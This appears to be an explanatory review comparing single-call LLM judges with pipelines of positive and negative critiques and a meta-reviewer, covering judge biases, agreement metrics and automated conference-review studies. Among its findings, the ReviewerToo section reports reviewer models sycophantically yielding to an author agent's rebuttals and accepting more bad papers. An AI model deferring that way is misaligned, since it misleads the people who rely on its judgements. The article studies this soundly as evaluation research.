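# Judging with separate positive and negative critiques and a meta-reviewer, compared with a single LLM call

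## How a single judge and a critique pipeline work, and how they are compared

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that scores an item or chooses the better of two in place of a human rater. The item may be a chatbot's answer, a summary, a school essay or a research paper. According to *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026), LLM judges came into use because human raters are slow, expensive and often disagree, while older automatic metrics, which compare an output with a reference text, work poorly on open-ended writing. Developers now use LLM judges to rank models, filter training data and supply the reward signal when they train new models.

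Usually, a single-call judge reads the item once and gives a verdict. A critique pipeline splits the work into separate calls. One call, the advocate, argues for the item regardless of how the model would otherwise judge it. Another, the critic, looks for faults. A final call, the meta-reviewer, reads what they wrote and decides. Papers also call the meta-reviewer the grader, judge, area chair or adjudicator. Some pipelines use only the advocate or only the critic. The design copies courts and peer review, but it is not obvious that it still works when one model writes all the parts.

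### What one call does, and where it goes wrong

A judge can score one item on a scale (pointwise judging) or compare two answers to the same question and name the better one (pairwise judging). You et al. write either kind of verdict as ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the item and C is whatever else the judge receives, such as the question, a scoring guide (rubric) and perhaps some marked examples. The judge can therefore draw only on x, C and what the model learned in training. Adding an advocate and a critic brings in no new facts unless one of them can search or run code.

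Single-call judges have several well-known faults, some of which have faded. The best known is position bias, a preference for an answer because of its position. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, swapped the two answers in 439 pairs and measured how many more verdicts changed than when they sent the same prompt again. The excess was 37 and 21 percentage points for two judges from 2024, and at most 6 points for five models from 2026. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found that the bias varied widely among 21 judges, some of them small or old. The share of wins for one position differed from one half by 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Judging each pair in both orders exposes any remaining bias but requires a second call.

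It is no longer safe to say in general that LLM judges favour long answers. Norman and colleagues measured almost no correlation between a judge's verdict and the difference in length (under 0.011 for every judge). *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that most of its models favour the longer answer, while Claude Sonnet 4 favours the shorter. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, all five 2026 judges too often decided against the better answer once it contained padding.

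A judge may also favour text that its own model wrote, but much of the measured effect seems to come from uncertainty about hard items. When *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) controlled for how good each judge was at the task, the apparent self-preference on a set of mathematics problems fell by almost 99%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, seven of eleven models still showed a significant preference for their own answers.

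Leniency is the best-supported fault of LLM judges. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 models check feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Later work on other tasks also found leniency. In *OSReward* (2026), which tests judges of AI agents that operate a computer, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections three to one. Four of the five judges in *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) scored more generously than human experts. A dedicated critic seems more likely to correct leniency than the judges' other faults.

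### One answer, judged both ways

Take an invented case. A user asks why water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, and what that means for cooking pasta. The chatbot replies:

> Water boils when its vapour pressure equals the pressure of the air around it. Air pressure falls with height, so at 3,000 metres water boils at about 90 °C. Your pasta will cook faster there, so you can take it out a couple of minutes early.

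The physics and the figure are right, but the advice is wrong because pasta takes longer to cook in water at 90 °C than at 100 °C. Suppose human raters give the answer 2 out of 5.

A single-call judge reads the question, the answer and a rubric that asks for accuracy and usefulness on a scale from 1 to 5. It returns a sentence or two and a number: the explanation is clear and correct, the answer covers both parts of the question, 4. (A strong current model would probably catch an error this plain. The pasta stands in for whatever error a given judge misses.)

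In the pipeline, the advocate receives the same material plus a stance prompt, an instruction that sets whether a reviewer is favourable or unfavourable. It returns an argument that the mechanism and the figure are right and that the user gets something to act on. Real stance prompts can be less one-sided. The one in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) assigns each debater an answer to defend before a judge, but also tells the debater to adopt valid points from the other side.

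The critic receives the question, the answer and the rubric, but not the advocate's text, with instructions to find the most serious faults. It reports that the advice is backwards, because pasta cooks more slowly at 90 °C, and that the answer never mentions salting the water. It includes the second complaint only because its instructions are to find faults, and it would have found something to criticize in a perfect answer too.

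The meta-reviewer reads the question, the answer and both critiques. It accepts the objection about cooking time, drops the one about salt, gives credit for the explanation and returns a score of 2.

The critic had no more knowledge of physics to draw on than the single call did, but it was instructed to look for errors. The meta-reviewer then had to recognise a good objection, which is often easier than finding one, and this is the main argument for the pipeline. When the meta-reviewer cannot check an objection, it is left with two confident texts, and the existence of a negative critique is not evidence of a flaw because the critic always objects. The meta-reviewer may then side with the critique it reads first or with the harsher one. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a remark calling a piece of work poor usually sways a judge more than a remark calling it good.

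### How the designs differ

Published systems vary this scheme, and the variations affect how one should read their results.

The critiques may be written in parallel, as with the pasta, so that neither writer sees the other's text, or in sequence, so that each call responds to the one before. In CourtEval, as Yu (2025) describes it in *When AIs Judge AIs*, a grader gives a score, a critic attacks it, a defender answers the critic, and the grader revises the score. A sequence lets a later call rebut a bad objection, but You and colleagues point out that a flaw in an early step constrains every later one.

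The critics may give scores or only argue. *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi, 2024) compares two answers, each with advocates who only argue, and a separate judge scores the arguments. *Beyond Consensus* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead studied a strict and a lenient judge who both score the text, read each other's scores and reasons, and then revise. When critics give scores, their stance can affect the verdict through the number alone, without a supporting argument.

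One model may fill every role, or several may share them. A single model brings the same blind spots to each role. If it wrongly believes that food cooks faster at high altitude, the critic will not point out that error and the meta-reviewer will not notice the omission. Mixing models helps less than one might hope. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of 71 models in which two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third by chance.

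The last step is to produce a verdict. A meta-reviewer can reject a bad argument, but no later step corrects its own mistakes. Song and colleagues use an average, which excludes nothing. D3 takes the majority verdict from a jury of several judge calls.

### Measuring agreement with people

Nearly all these studies measure how closely the judge's verdicts match those of human raters. They use different metrics, and the choice of metric can reverse a conclusion.

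Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the human ones. When most items are good, it makes lenient judges look better than they are. In the notation of *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), q₁ is the probability that the judge is right about a good item and q₀ the probability that it is right about a bad one. If a share π of the items is good, accuracy is πq₁ + (1 − π)q₀. Balanced accuracy is (q₁ + q₀)/2. In round figures from Jain and colleagues, q₁ is 96%, q₀ is 25% and 7.5% of the items are bad. Accuracy is then about 91%, which is lower than the 92.5% that a judge would get by approving everything. Balanced accuracy is about 60% for the judge in the example and 50% for one that approves everything.

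Balanced accuracy also helps to tell better judgement from mere strictness. In that study, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 53.5% of the bad feedback, the highest rate of any model, but accepted only 83.8% of the good, the lowest. Its balanced accuracy is about 69%, so its strictness gained more on bad feedback than it lost on good feedback. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends the measure for judges but also recommends checking the two error rates separately, since some users care far more about one of them.

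Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by luck. With pₒ for the observed agreement and pₑ for the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Suppose a human passes 80 of 100 answers and a judge passes 90. They both pass 75 and both fail 5, so they agree on 80. Chance alone would give agreement of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so kappa, which corrects for chance, is (0.80 − 0.74)/(1 − 0.74), or 0.23. Norman and colleagues warn that a judge with "85% agreement" on MT-Bench, a widely used set of paired chatbot answers, has a kappa of only about 0.48. Chance probably explains less of that gap than they suggest, because with their figure of one third for chance agreement, 85% would give a kappa of nearly 0.78. The 85% leaves out pairs that people called a tie, which may account for much of the remaining gap.

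For scores on a scale, studies mostly use Spearman correlation (ρ) and root-mean-square error (RMSE). Spearman correlation compares rankings, and is 1 when the judge and humans put the items in the same order. Without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an item's two ranks and n is the number of items. RMSE compares the scores themselves, and is the square root of the mean squared difference between the judge's scores and the humans' scores. Here is an example with five invented essays and two judges.

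| Essay | Humans | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Spearman correlation | | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| RMSE | | 1.0 | 0.32 |

Judge A ranks the essays perfectly but scores each one a point too low, so with a pass mark of 3 it fails two essays that the humans would pass. Judge B swaps two essays and is otherwise right. Either judge would work for picking the best essay for a prize, but a school with a pass mark would do better with Judge B. The school could instead add a point to all of Judge A's scores, but only if it had some human scores to measure the offset.

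This happens with real judges. Song and colleagues tested single judges on Korean school essays and averaged the results over six models. Judges with a strict stance prompt ranked the essays almost as well as judges with a neutral one (a correlation of 0.499 against 0.504), but their RMSE was much higher (0.973 against 0.644). Reporting only the correlation would have hidden this larger error.

### Three explanations for any gain

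Yu's review lists several multi-agent judges, including CourtEval, that agreed with people more closely than single-model methods did. However, You et al. compared several more elaborate judges with single models trained to judge, and found no consistent advantage for the elaborate judges on three standard benchmarks.

Even a clean win over a single call leaves the cause open, because a pipeline changes several things at once.

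It may just have a better prompt. The critic's instructions say what to look for, and a single call might do as well with the same instructions. Prompts alone can move a judge a long way. In *ChartJudgeBench* (2026), four marked examples in the prompt raised the share of bad chart edits that Gemini-3-Pro rejected from 64.0% to 84.3%, and GPT-5.2 went from 69.6% to 82.5%, with no critic anywhere. (One weaker model did not benefit at all, and a rise in rejections does not by itself rule out plain strictness.)

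Or the gain may come from more samples. A model's verdicts vary from call to call, and combining several reduces the noise. If a judge is right 70% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority of three is right 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4% of the time, without any debate. Errors are seldom independent, though. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the votes in juries made up of one Qwen3 model, and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models, so the extra votes were close to duplicates. Other juries have gained a good deal from extra votes. In D3's breakdown, 8.8 of the 12.6 points gained over a single juror came from using five.

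The gain can be attributed to the opposed arguments only if neither of these explains it. Showing that requires an equal-call baseline, meaning a simpler method given as many calls or tokens as the pipeline, such as repeated single-call judging with a vote. A stronger experiment also includes a neutral pair, as Song and colleagues did, in which two calls have the same exchange but share one neutral prompt. If the neutral pair does as well as the opposed pair, the opposition did not contribute to the gain.

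Debate among models has often shown little advantage over baselines that use the same number of calls. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) quotes an earlier finding that majority voting accounts for most of the gains credited to debate. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), debate beat a single call by 3.3 to 6.6 points on three sets of questions, but had no advantage over nine votes from the same model. Those models were answering questions rather than judging answers, but in *CLIN* (2026), where three models scored creative writing in Persian, debate also did about as well as a majority vote. *MADIAVE* (2025) is one exception. On working out product attributes that a listing only implies, it reports 85.68% for one call, 86.69% for a vote of ten and 87.91% for a debate of ten calls. Debate therefore scored 1.2 points higher than voting, though the debating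 calls also received more input text.

The fact-checking study by Pavlíček and colleagues comes closest to a direct test of a critique pipeline. It used one small open model in every role to label 300 claims from supplied evidence. In the pipeline, an advocate and a challenger proposed findings with quotations, an auditor assessed each quotation without knowing whether it was offered for or against the claim, and a fixed rule turned the surviving findings into a verdict. A single call was right on 186 claims and a vote of five calls on 196. The pipeline alone used roughly as much compute as the vote but was right on 164, mostly because it declined to decide on 132 claims. Letting it overrule the single call only when it reached a verdict brought the total to 195. The one-claim difference between that combination and the vote has a 95% interval from −4.0 to +3.3 percentage points, so the study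 does not rule out a small benefit or harm from the opposed roles.

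## Conference papers: reviews written to order and a simulated area chair

Peer review at a machine-learning conference works much like a critique pipeline. Several reviewers read a submission, list its strengths and weaknesses and score it, and an area chair reads their reviews and recommends a decision. Researchers who automate this process often test it on papers from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), because ICLR publishes its reviews and decisions for rejected papers as well as accepted ones. They can then compare a model's decisions with the conference's.

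### Reviews with the verdict fixed in advance

In *Gen-Review*, Demetrio, Apruzzese and colleagues (2025) used an LLM to write positive and negative reviews of conference papers, but had no meta-reviewer. They collected the 32,652 papers submitted to ICLR from 2018 to 2025 and generated 81,850 reviews, three for each of about 27,000 papers. They used ChatPDF, a web service for asking questions about a PDF, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o models at the time.

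All three prompts ask for a summary, a review covering soundness, novelty, clarity and significance, and a rating from 1 to 10, where 5 means just below the acceptance threshold and 6 just above it. The neutral prompt adds no other instructions. The negative prompt also tells the model to make sure the text supports a negative recommendation, and ends by forbidding any rating above 5. The positive prompt does the same for a positive recommendation, and forbids any rating below 6.

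| Prompt | Ratings allowed | Ratings the model gave |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1 to 10 | nearly all 6 or higher, most often 8; only 35 reviews gave a 5 |
| Positive | 6 to 10 | almost all 8 or 9; two reviews gave a 7 |
| Negative | 1 to 5 | all 5 or lower, mostly 4 |

The slanted prompts decided which side of the threshold a rating would fall on, so the model only chose how far from the threshold to go. It made a mild critic and an enthusiastic advocate. On this scale a 4 means "Ok but not good enough", and the model could have gone down to 1, while a 9 places a paper in the top 15% of accepted work. (The model followed the limit on ratings better than the limit on length. Its main reviews rarely passed 700 words, although the prompt asked for at least 800.)

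In the neutral ratings, the single-call judge placed only 35 of some 27,000 papers below the threshold, whereas ICLR rejects roughly two-thirds of its submissions. When Demetrio and colleagues compared these ratings with the real decisions, most disagreements were over papers that ICLR had rejected. The model's balanced accuracy must therefore be close to 50%, the level expected by chance.

The slant also changed the wording. The word "innovative" appears about twice per positive review and once in every two negative ones, and nearly half of the negative reviews contain it. The negative reviews use the word "weakness" slightly less often than the neutral ones do. These counts suggest that the model often wrote much the same review in a different tone, though they cannot show whether the criticisms were correct.

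### What a meta-reviewer can learn from a one-sided review

Suppose a meta-reviewer receives one of these negative reviews and looks only at the verdict. Call a paper good if the conference would accept it. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the paper is good after seeing the verdict:

odds after = odds before × P(verdict | good paper) / P(verdict | bad paper).

Under the negative prompt, good and bad papers are both rejected with probability 1. The fraction is therefore 1, and the rejection should not change the meta-reviewer's opinion of the paper. The same holds for an acceptance under the positive prompt. Having both verdicts does not help either, since the meta-reviewer could have predicted them without reading the paper. Averaging the scores is misleading because a typical 4 and a typical 8 average to 6, which would put nearly every paper just above the threshold.

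The exact rating might still contain a little information. If the model gave its 9s to strong papers and its 8s to weaker ones, a meta-reviewer could use the difference. Demetrio and colleagues compared only the neutral ratings with decisions, so this is untested.

Everything else has to come from the evidence that the review cites. The same formula applies to a single objection, which counts against a paper only to the extent that critics can substantiate it more often for bad papers than for good ones. "The experiments are limited" fits almost any paper, so its fraction is close to 1. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), Yamada, Lange and colleagues raised a more specific objection. They examined the code behind an AI-written paper and found that about 57% of its test set might also be in its training set, which can make a model look better than it is. An area chair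 should care about that objection even if it comes from a critic told to be negative. The three human reviewers who recommended accepting the paper at a workshop had instead asked for a clearer motivation and broader experiments. A critic that reads only the PDF would probably have missed the overlap too.

Current models raise many objections, most of them defensible. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a panel checked the complaints that AI reviewers made about clean copies of real papers. GPT-5.5 raised 131 complaints about 15 machine-learning papers, or nearly nine per paper, and the panel judged only 12 of them clearly false. A more structured prompt reduced the total to 69, of which 9 were clearly false, so the false share rose from 9% to 13%. For most of the other systems, the false share was also below 10%. A meta-reviewer therefore has to judge how much each complaint matters,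 because removing only the plainly wrong ones would still leave a long list of faults for a clean paper.

A critic that must object can't indicate that a paper has no major flaws, so a pipeline designer can recover some information by letting the critic return an empty list, which then counts as evidence in the paper's favour. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study in which 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature-family journals, uses a reviewer prompt that allows zero to five major criticisms. The prompt also warns the model that experts will check its claims.

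### The AI Scientist's reviewer in 2024

The paper with the overlapping test set came from the AI Scientist, a system that designs machine-learning experiments, runs them and writes up the results. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, built it with university researchers. They added an automated reviewer to grade the hundreds of papers it generated. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes the original reviewer, which ran on GPT-4o and worked as follows.

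1. A program extracts the text from the PDF. The model reads it together with the reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS, another large conference, and one example review. It returns lists of strengths and weaknesses, several scores and a decision to accept or reject.
2. The model rereads its own review and revises it, for up to five rounds. This is self-reflection.
3. The system generates five such reviews independently.
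4. A further call, in the role of area chair, combines the five into one meta-review in the same format.

Every reviewer has instructions to be critical and to reject a paper when in doubt. All five share this mildly negative prompt, and none is assigned to defend the paper.

Lu and colleagues tested the system on 500 papers from ICLR 2022. It matched the conference's decision 70% of the time. For comparison they used an experiment from 2021, in which NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, and the two agreed on 73%. The numbers look close, but the reviewer got there by rejecting almost everything. It accepted only 4% of the papers that ICLR had rejected (its false positive rate) and rejected 76% of those that ICLR had accepted (its false negative rate). These rates imply that about 36% of the papers were acceptances, in which case a reviewer that rejected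 every paper would have scored around 64%. (The published table gives 59% for that baseline, which does not fit the other rows.)

Accepting every paper with an overall score of 6 or more, instead of using the model's own decisions, raised balanced accuracy from 60% to 65%, compared with 66% for the human committees, although accuracy fell to 66%. The model's ranking of the papers was more informative than its decisions, and the stance prompt had probably set the cut-off in the wrong place. Models also don't always follow a stance prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given the same instruction to reject when unsure, accepted 95% of the papers the conference had rejected.

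Lu and colleagues also tested the steps by switching them on and off. Self-reflection and the example review each added about 2 percentage points of accuracy. Using five reviews and an area chair did not improve performance, but it can reduce variance, making a paper less likely to get a different result on a second run. Each paper-level review cost $0.25 to $0.50.

One of their comparisons needs more care than it has received. The model's scores correlated at 0.18 with the average score of a paper's human reviewers, while two human reviewers correlated with each other at only 0.14. Lu and colleagues take this to mean that the model agrees with the average reviewer better than individual reviewers agree with each other. That is true, but an average of several people is less noisy than one person, so anyone's scores should correlate with it better. If any two reviewers correlate at r, one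 reviewer should correlate with the average of k others at

r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r).

ICLR papers had about four reviews each that year. With r = 0.14 and k = 4, the formula gives 0.23, so a human reviewer would probably have beaten the model in a like-for-like comparison.

### The 2026 version, with slanted prompts as a test

Yamada and colleagues rebuilt the reviewer around o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. The new base prompt only describes the model as an AI researcher reviewing for a prestigious venue. They made an instruction to reject when uncertain one of the variants they tested, along with an instruction to accept when uncertain.

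| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63% | 74% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 3% | 88% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58% | 15% | 65% |
| o4-mini, base prompt | 72% | 45% | 15% |
| o4-mini, told to accept when unsure | 56% | 88% | 0% |
| o4-mini, told to reject when unsure | 73% | 18% | 41% |
| o4-mini, three reviews and an area chair | 66% | 43% | 15% |
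| o4-mini, five reviews and an area chair | 77% | 42% | 9% |

They chose o4-mini because it had the best balanced accuracy of the four models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had higher plain accuracy, 68% against 65%, because they rejected far more papers and most papers deserved rejection. They kept the base prompt because neither slant meaningfully improved the results, and they added the five reviews because this was the only technique that improved every measure. The margins of error on balanced accuracy are at least 10 points in each direction, so most of these differences could be due to chance. All four models are also well behind today's best.

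GPT-4o rejected 88% of the papers that ICLR had accepted, whereas in *Gen-Review* models of the same family accepted nearly every paper when asked for a rating the way ChatPDF users would ask. Neither test used an advocate or a critic. The form of the request, which here included NeurIPS guidelines and called for an explicit decision, seems to have been enough to make the reviewing very strict instead of very lenient.

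The slanted prompts are the closest thing in this study to an advocate and a critic. Unlike those in *Gen-Review*, they bias the verdict without fixing it, so the verdict still carries some information, and it carries more when it goes against the bias. With the base prompt, the reviewer accepts good papers 1.9 times as often as bad ones (85% against 45%). When it is told to reject if unsure, the ratio rises to 3.3 (59% against 18%), which makes an acceptance stronger evidence that a paper is good. When it is told to accept if unsure, the ratio is only 1.1, so an acceptance is almost no evidence of quality. A rejection under that prompt, however, is strong evidence that a paper is bad, because the reviewer rejected 12% of the bad papers and none of the good ones.

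A pipeline could use this by trusting the critic's acceptances and the advocate's rejections, and sending only the remaining papers to a meta-reviewer. If 35% of submissions are good, the two reviewers in the table would disagree on about 60% of submissions, and the meta-reviewer would have to judge those by the reviewers' arguments. Yamada and colleagues tested each slant separately and did not give both reviews to an area chair.

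Their final system does not use opposing critiques. Its five reviews come from one model and one prompt, so it can test whether repetition and synthesis help, but not whether opposing critiques do. The chair's prompt asks the model to "find consensus, and respect the opinion of all the reviewers", so it is not designed for disputes either. The prompt as printed includes the five reviews and the guidelines but not the paper, so the chair cannot check whether an objection is true.

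Even the gain from repetition is uncertain. Balanced accuracy went from 72% with one review to 66% with three and 77% with five, an odd pattern if more reviews help. Averaging the two rates of correct decisions implied by the error rates gives a steadier rise, from 70% to 71% to 74.5%. Yamada and colleagues do not report a simple vote over the same five reviews, so any gain could come entirely from averaging out noise rather than from the chair's reading of the reviews.

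They then ran the five-review system on 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, and it scored 69%, with a false positive rate of 45% and a false negative rate of 17%. A single o4-mini review had almost the same error rates in the smaller test (45% and 15%). The 5-point gain that justified the extra calls is no longer visible, although the larger test reports no single-review result and its papers may have been harder. On papers from 2025, which o4-mini could not have seen in training, the system scored 66%, level with the human committees. It made different mistakes, accepting 52% of the papers that ICLR had rejected, compared with a false positive rate of 17% for the committees.

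The accepted papers in these tests were also final versions, revised after review, while the rejected ones were original submissions. Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias the results slightly. Some of the difference the reviewer detected may come from improvements that authors made after acceptance.

### ReviewerToo: thirteen personas and a chair that checks facts

*ReviewerToo* (Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues, 2025) includes favourable and unfavourable reviewers among a larger panel, with a meta-reviewer acting as area chair. The pipeline first searches the literature and summarises related papers. Then gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, assesses the submission as 13 reviewer personas. The "critical" persona looks for flaws and leans towards rejection, the "permissive" one assumes good faith and leans towards acceptance, and the "default" one has no slant.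 Most of the others differ in what they focus on. The "theorist" examines the logic of the ideas, the "empiricist" examines the experiments, and the "pedagogical" reviewer examines the clarity of the explanations. An author agent then answers the criticisms, and the meta-reviewer reads the whole record.

This meta-reviewer can do more than the AI Scientist's chair. It checks the reviewers' claims against the manuscript and the literature summary, discards unsupported ones, and weights the rest by importance.

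The test set, ICLR-2k, has 1,963 submissions to ICLR 2025, about 45% of them accepted. It includes all 593 papers that ICLR chose for talks or spotlights but only 300 of the 3,115 other accepted papers. Talks and spotlights therefore make up two thirds of the accepted papers in the test set, compared with 16% at the conference, so the task is probably easier than real reviewing.

| Reviewer | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
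|---|---|---|
| Critical | 53.6% | 50.1% |
| Permissive | 46.8% | 50.3% |
| Default | 70.6% | 71.5% |
| Pedagogical | 70.3% | 68.9% |
| Empiricist | 67.6% | 66.1% |
| Theorist | 71.9% | 72.1% |
| Majority vote of all personas | 75.1% | 75.2% |
| Meta-reviewer with the top three personas | 74.8% | 76.3% |
| Meta-reviewer with the top three and a base reviewer | 61.2% | 63.6% |
| Meta-reviewer with all personas, META (ALL) | 81.8% | 80.1% |
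| Average human reviewer | 83.9% | 84.1% |

The critical and permissive personas again perform at about the level of a coin toss, as in *Gen-Review*, even though their prompts only describe an attitude. The published precision and recall imply that the critical persona accepted only one or two papers in the whole set and the permissive persona rejected about six. All of those verdicts seem to have been right. As with o4-mini, verdicts against the reviewer's slant were reliable, but here they were too rare to be useful.

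META (ALL) beats the best persona in the table, the theorist, by 9.9 points of accuracy and the majority vote by 6.7 points. The majority vote is the more important comparison because it uses 13 calls with 13 different prompts, which makes it close to an equal-call baseline. The 83.9% for human reviewers is an unfairly high bar because their scores helped determine the decisions being predicted.

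META (ALL)'s real lead over the vote is probably smaller than 6.7 points. On a sample split almost evenly between acceptances and rejections, accuracy and balanced accuracy should nearly coincide, as they do for the vote. META (ALL)'s accuracy is 1.7 points higher than its balanced accuracy, and its published precision is too low for such a gap to occur on this mix of papers. The figures would fit a set with more rejections, so some papers may have dropped out of that run. The lead is 4.9 points in balanced accuracy and 4.2 points in F1, which combines precision and recall (79.3 against 75.1).

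A better prompt also closes part of the gap. In a separate set of runs, Sahu and colleagues removed the conference guidelines and the literature summary from some personas' prompts. The pedagogical persona then reached an F1 of 75.5, slightly above the vote of all 13 personas and less than 4 points below META (ALL). Removing the guidelines helped two of the three personas they tested, although they write that it consistently hurts. Choosing the best of many prompts after seeing the results overstates how good that prompt is, so it would have to be tested on new papers.

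The meta-reviewer's remaining lead could come from the fact-checker, the literature summary and the author's reply, none of which a vote can use. Its performance also depends heavily on which reviewers are included. It scored 74.8% with the top three personas, and adding one base reviewer cut that to 61.2%. Losing 13.6 points because of one more review suggests that the meta-reviewer does not weigh each point on its merits.

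The author agent's reply gives some evidence about advocates. The author agent reads the criticisms, argues against them and may promise revisions. The reviewers can then change their recommendations, which got worse after the reply. With the guidelines and the literature summary in place, F1 fell from 71.9 to 63.6 for the theorist, from 68.2 to 63.0 for the pedagogical persona and from 70.7 to 60.4 for the empiricist, as the reviewers accepted more bad papers. Sahu and colleagues suspect sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with whoever is addressing them. Human authors also defend their papers, but this defence came from a model that could promise new experiments without having to run them. An advocate that speaks last may undo good criticism when the reviewers are inclined to agree with it.

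The pipeline's reviews also show how a false objection can lead to the right verdict. One submission, on hiding watermarks in images, received good scores from its human reviewers, but the area chair rejected it. The pedagogical persona also recommended rejection, partly because "Figures are referenced but missing" and because line numbers ran through the text. The personas read a plain-text conversion of each paper, which had almost certainly removed the figures and kept the line numbers that ICLR prints on submissions. The empiricist also complained about the line numbers. A meta-reviewer could easily take this agreement as confirmation, and a fact-checker reading the same converted text would find the complaint accurate.

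Sahu and colleagues also list an ensemble of just the permissive and critical personas as a baseline, but their main results table has no row for it. This baseline would have come closest to the design of one advocate, one critic and a judge. The two personas' votes would have tied on all but about eight papers, so the meta-reviewer would have had to decide almost every case from the text of the reviews.

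## CourtEval: a score attacked by a critic and answered by a defender

The peer-review studies never tested one critic and one defender on their own. Kumar, Nargund and Sridhar (2025) came closer in *CourtEval*, but with much shorter texts, which were summaries of news articles and replies in a conversation. They report that *CourtEval* agreed with human raters more closely than any method they compared it with, including two earlier systems whose designs they built on.

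### ChatEval and DEBATE

*ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the older of the two, has no fixed sides. It had several copies of one model discuss two chatbot answers and then vote, with each copy given a role such as critic, news author or member of the general public. The test used 80 open-ended questions, with the majority view of three human raters as the standard. A single ChatGPT call agreed with the humans on 53.8% of the questions. Two copies that discussed the answers with the same role description also reached 53.8%, and two copies with different roles reached 60%.

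That difference is five questions out of 80. In the conference version, Chan and colleagues (2024) ran the main tests five times and added an ensemble, which asks the model for verdicts under different roles and averages them without discussion. ChatGPT scored 53.7% with one call, 55.5% as an ensemble and 60.0% with discussion. GPT-4 scored 60.8%, 61.5% and 63.8% respectively, so discussion beat the ensemble by fewer than two questions. The results varied by only about one point from run to run, but every run used the same 80 questions, so the small variation is little evidence of how the methods would compare on new ones. Longer discussions brought no clear gain.

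*DEBATE* (Kim, Kim and Yoon, 2024) replaced the panel with a single scorer and a critic. A third agent, the commander, carries messages and keeps track of the earlier discussion. The critic plays devil's advocate, and its instructions end with "Try to criticize the score as much as possible." The scorer reads the criticism and scores again. They repeat this until the critic replies that there is no issue or the rounds run out, and the scorer's last score is final.

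As a control, Kim and colleagues ran the same system with a neutral critic, whose prompt only asks whether the score is accurate. They also ran G-Eval, a single-agent judge from 2023 that gives the model a set of evaluation steps for each criterion. These are the average Spearman correlations with human ratings on SummEval, a collection of rated news summaries:

| Judge | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
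| G-Eval | 0.387 | 0.533 |
| Scorer with a neutral critic | 0.350 | 0.507 |
| Scorer with a devil's advocate | 0.472 | 0.597 |

The neutral critic did worse than no critic, while the devil's advocate did clearly better. Both versions have the same roles and exchange messages the same way, so this is fairly good evidence that the critic's stance mattered. The comparison isn't quite clean, because the neutral prompt also lacks an instruction to reason step by step, and a neutral critic probably accepts a score sooner, which would mean it used fewer calls. Kim and colleagues did find that agreement with humans rose as they made the critic harsher, and the milder devil's-advocate prompts in that test do ask for step-by-step reasoning. Giving the critic a longer and more detailed prompt made almost no difference (0.601 against 0.597).

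One of the paper's examples shows how the harsher critic, the devil's advocate, affected the score. The scorer gave a summary 1 out of 5 for fluency because names such as "paul merson" weren't capitalized and there was a stray space before an apostrophe. Human raters had given it a 5. The neutral critic suggested that 1 might be too low, the scorer raised the score to 2, and the critic accepted that. The devil's advocate argued at length that the errors were minor and the meaning clear, and the scorer raised the score to 5.

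The devil's advocate argued in favour of the text because its instructions are to attack the score, and the score was too low. The negative reviewer in *Gen-Review*, by contrast, had to reject every paper.

### How CourtEval reaches a score

CourtEval keeps DEBATE's scorer and critic and adds a defender. Kumar and colleagues call the scorer the grader and the commander the controller. They describe the following procedure for judging one text on one criterion.

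1. The controller sends the grader the text, the criterion and the scoring instructions.
2. The grader returns a first score with its reasons.
3. The critic reads these and challenges the score as thoroughly as it can.
4. The defender reads the critic's argument and answers it in support of the original score.
5. The grader, now acting as the meta-reviewer, reads both arguments and keeps or changes its score.
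6. The critic examines the new score, and the cycle repeats until the critic or the defender gives a signal to stop.

The algorithm printed in the paper differs from this description. In it, the controller sends both the critic and the defender only the task and the current score. The defender never receives the critic's argument, although its prompt includes the instruction to "criticize feedback as much as possible". The defender would then be a second reviewer of the score, and any gain could not come from its rebuttals. The paper's worked examples fit the description better, because in them the defender comments on how harsh the critic was.

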